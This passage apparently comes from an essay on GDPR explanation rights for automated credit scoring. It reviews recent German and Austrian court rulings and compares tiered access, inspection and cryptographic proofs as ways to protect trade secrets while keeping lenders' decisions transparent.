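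Five weeks after the Court of Justice's ruling, a regional court in Munich, LG München II (2025), held that an agency need not explain its logic if no automated decision has taken place. It added that the agency could rely on trade secrecy to withhold its algorithm. This second point is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling if it means that the agency can decide for itself whether to withhold the information, without showing it to anyone.

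Later that month, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) took a position more favourable to consumers. A score can itself be an automated decision if another company's choice depends heavily on it. The court presumes this dependence if the company paid for the score, unless someone proves otherwise.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), is stricter. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind the score because it could have affected how he was allowed to pay. The higher court overturned that order on 11 June 2026. It requires a finding that a specific automated decision did affect him, not just that one might have.

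Getting an explanation therefore requires traceability. To show that a score decided his case, the man needs evidence of how the mail-order company used it. That evidence is in the company's records, if it kept any. Pryce would have less difficulty because Larkfield calculated the score, made the decision and logged both.

On the same day, the Austrian court ruled that general economic statistics do not become personal data just because an agency uses them to calculate someone's score, so the general right to see one's own data doesn't cover them. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* stresses that the ruling is narrow, because the court left open whether an agency might have to disclose such statistics when it explains its logic.

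### Limiting disclosure without losing transparency

A lender can protect secrets by giving people different levels of access, by letting an auditor or court inspect what others can't see, or by publishing cryptographic proofs about hidden records. These methods preserve different parts of transparency.

| Method | Traceability | Explainability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Full for the regulator, partial for the applicant | Preserved if each group gets an account it can use | The regulator can check it, but the applicant can't |
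| Inspection | Full for the inspector | Needs a separate explanation for the applicant | The inspector can test explanations against the model |
| Cryptographic proof | Shows that records are unchanged without publishing them | None | None from hashes alone |

With tiered access, Larkfield could give Pryce her inputs, the main reasons and the change that would have led to approval, and give a regulator the model and the full logs. This suits explainability, since Pryce would have little use for the model's 500 trees. But she can't tell whether the short version is true. CK, for example, received a clear statement of her score that apparently contradicted the profile behind the refusal.

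Inspection addresses that weakness. The GDPR gives regulators access to all the information they need for their work, and binds their staff to secrecy even after they leave. Courts could follow the EU rules for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, which let a judge restrict documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The judge can also publish a version of the decision with the secrets removed. An inspector could also look at other applicants' scores, as the Vienna expert wanted, without showing them to CK.

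Cryptographic proof requires the least trust in people. The system that Chen and colleagues built can show that one person's records are intact without revealing anyone else's, but it doesn't make a model easier to understand. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, Larkfield could prove that the model with a published hash gave Pryce 0.27, or that its surrogate agreed with that model on a stated share of applications. Such proofs take a lot of computation for large models, and Pryce would still need an explanation in words.

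Regulators can't inspect every refusal, but they can check a random sample of a lender's refusal letters against its model. If 1% of the letters gave false reasons, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Such checks would protect applicants as a group without making the model public. An applicant who doubts her own letter would still have to ask the regulator to check it.
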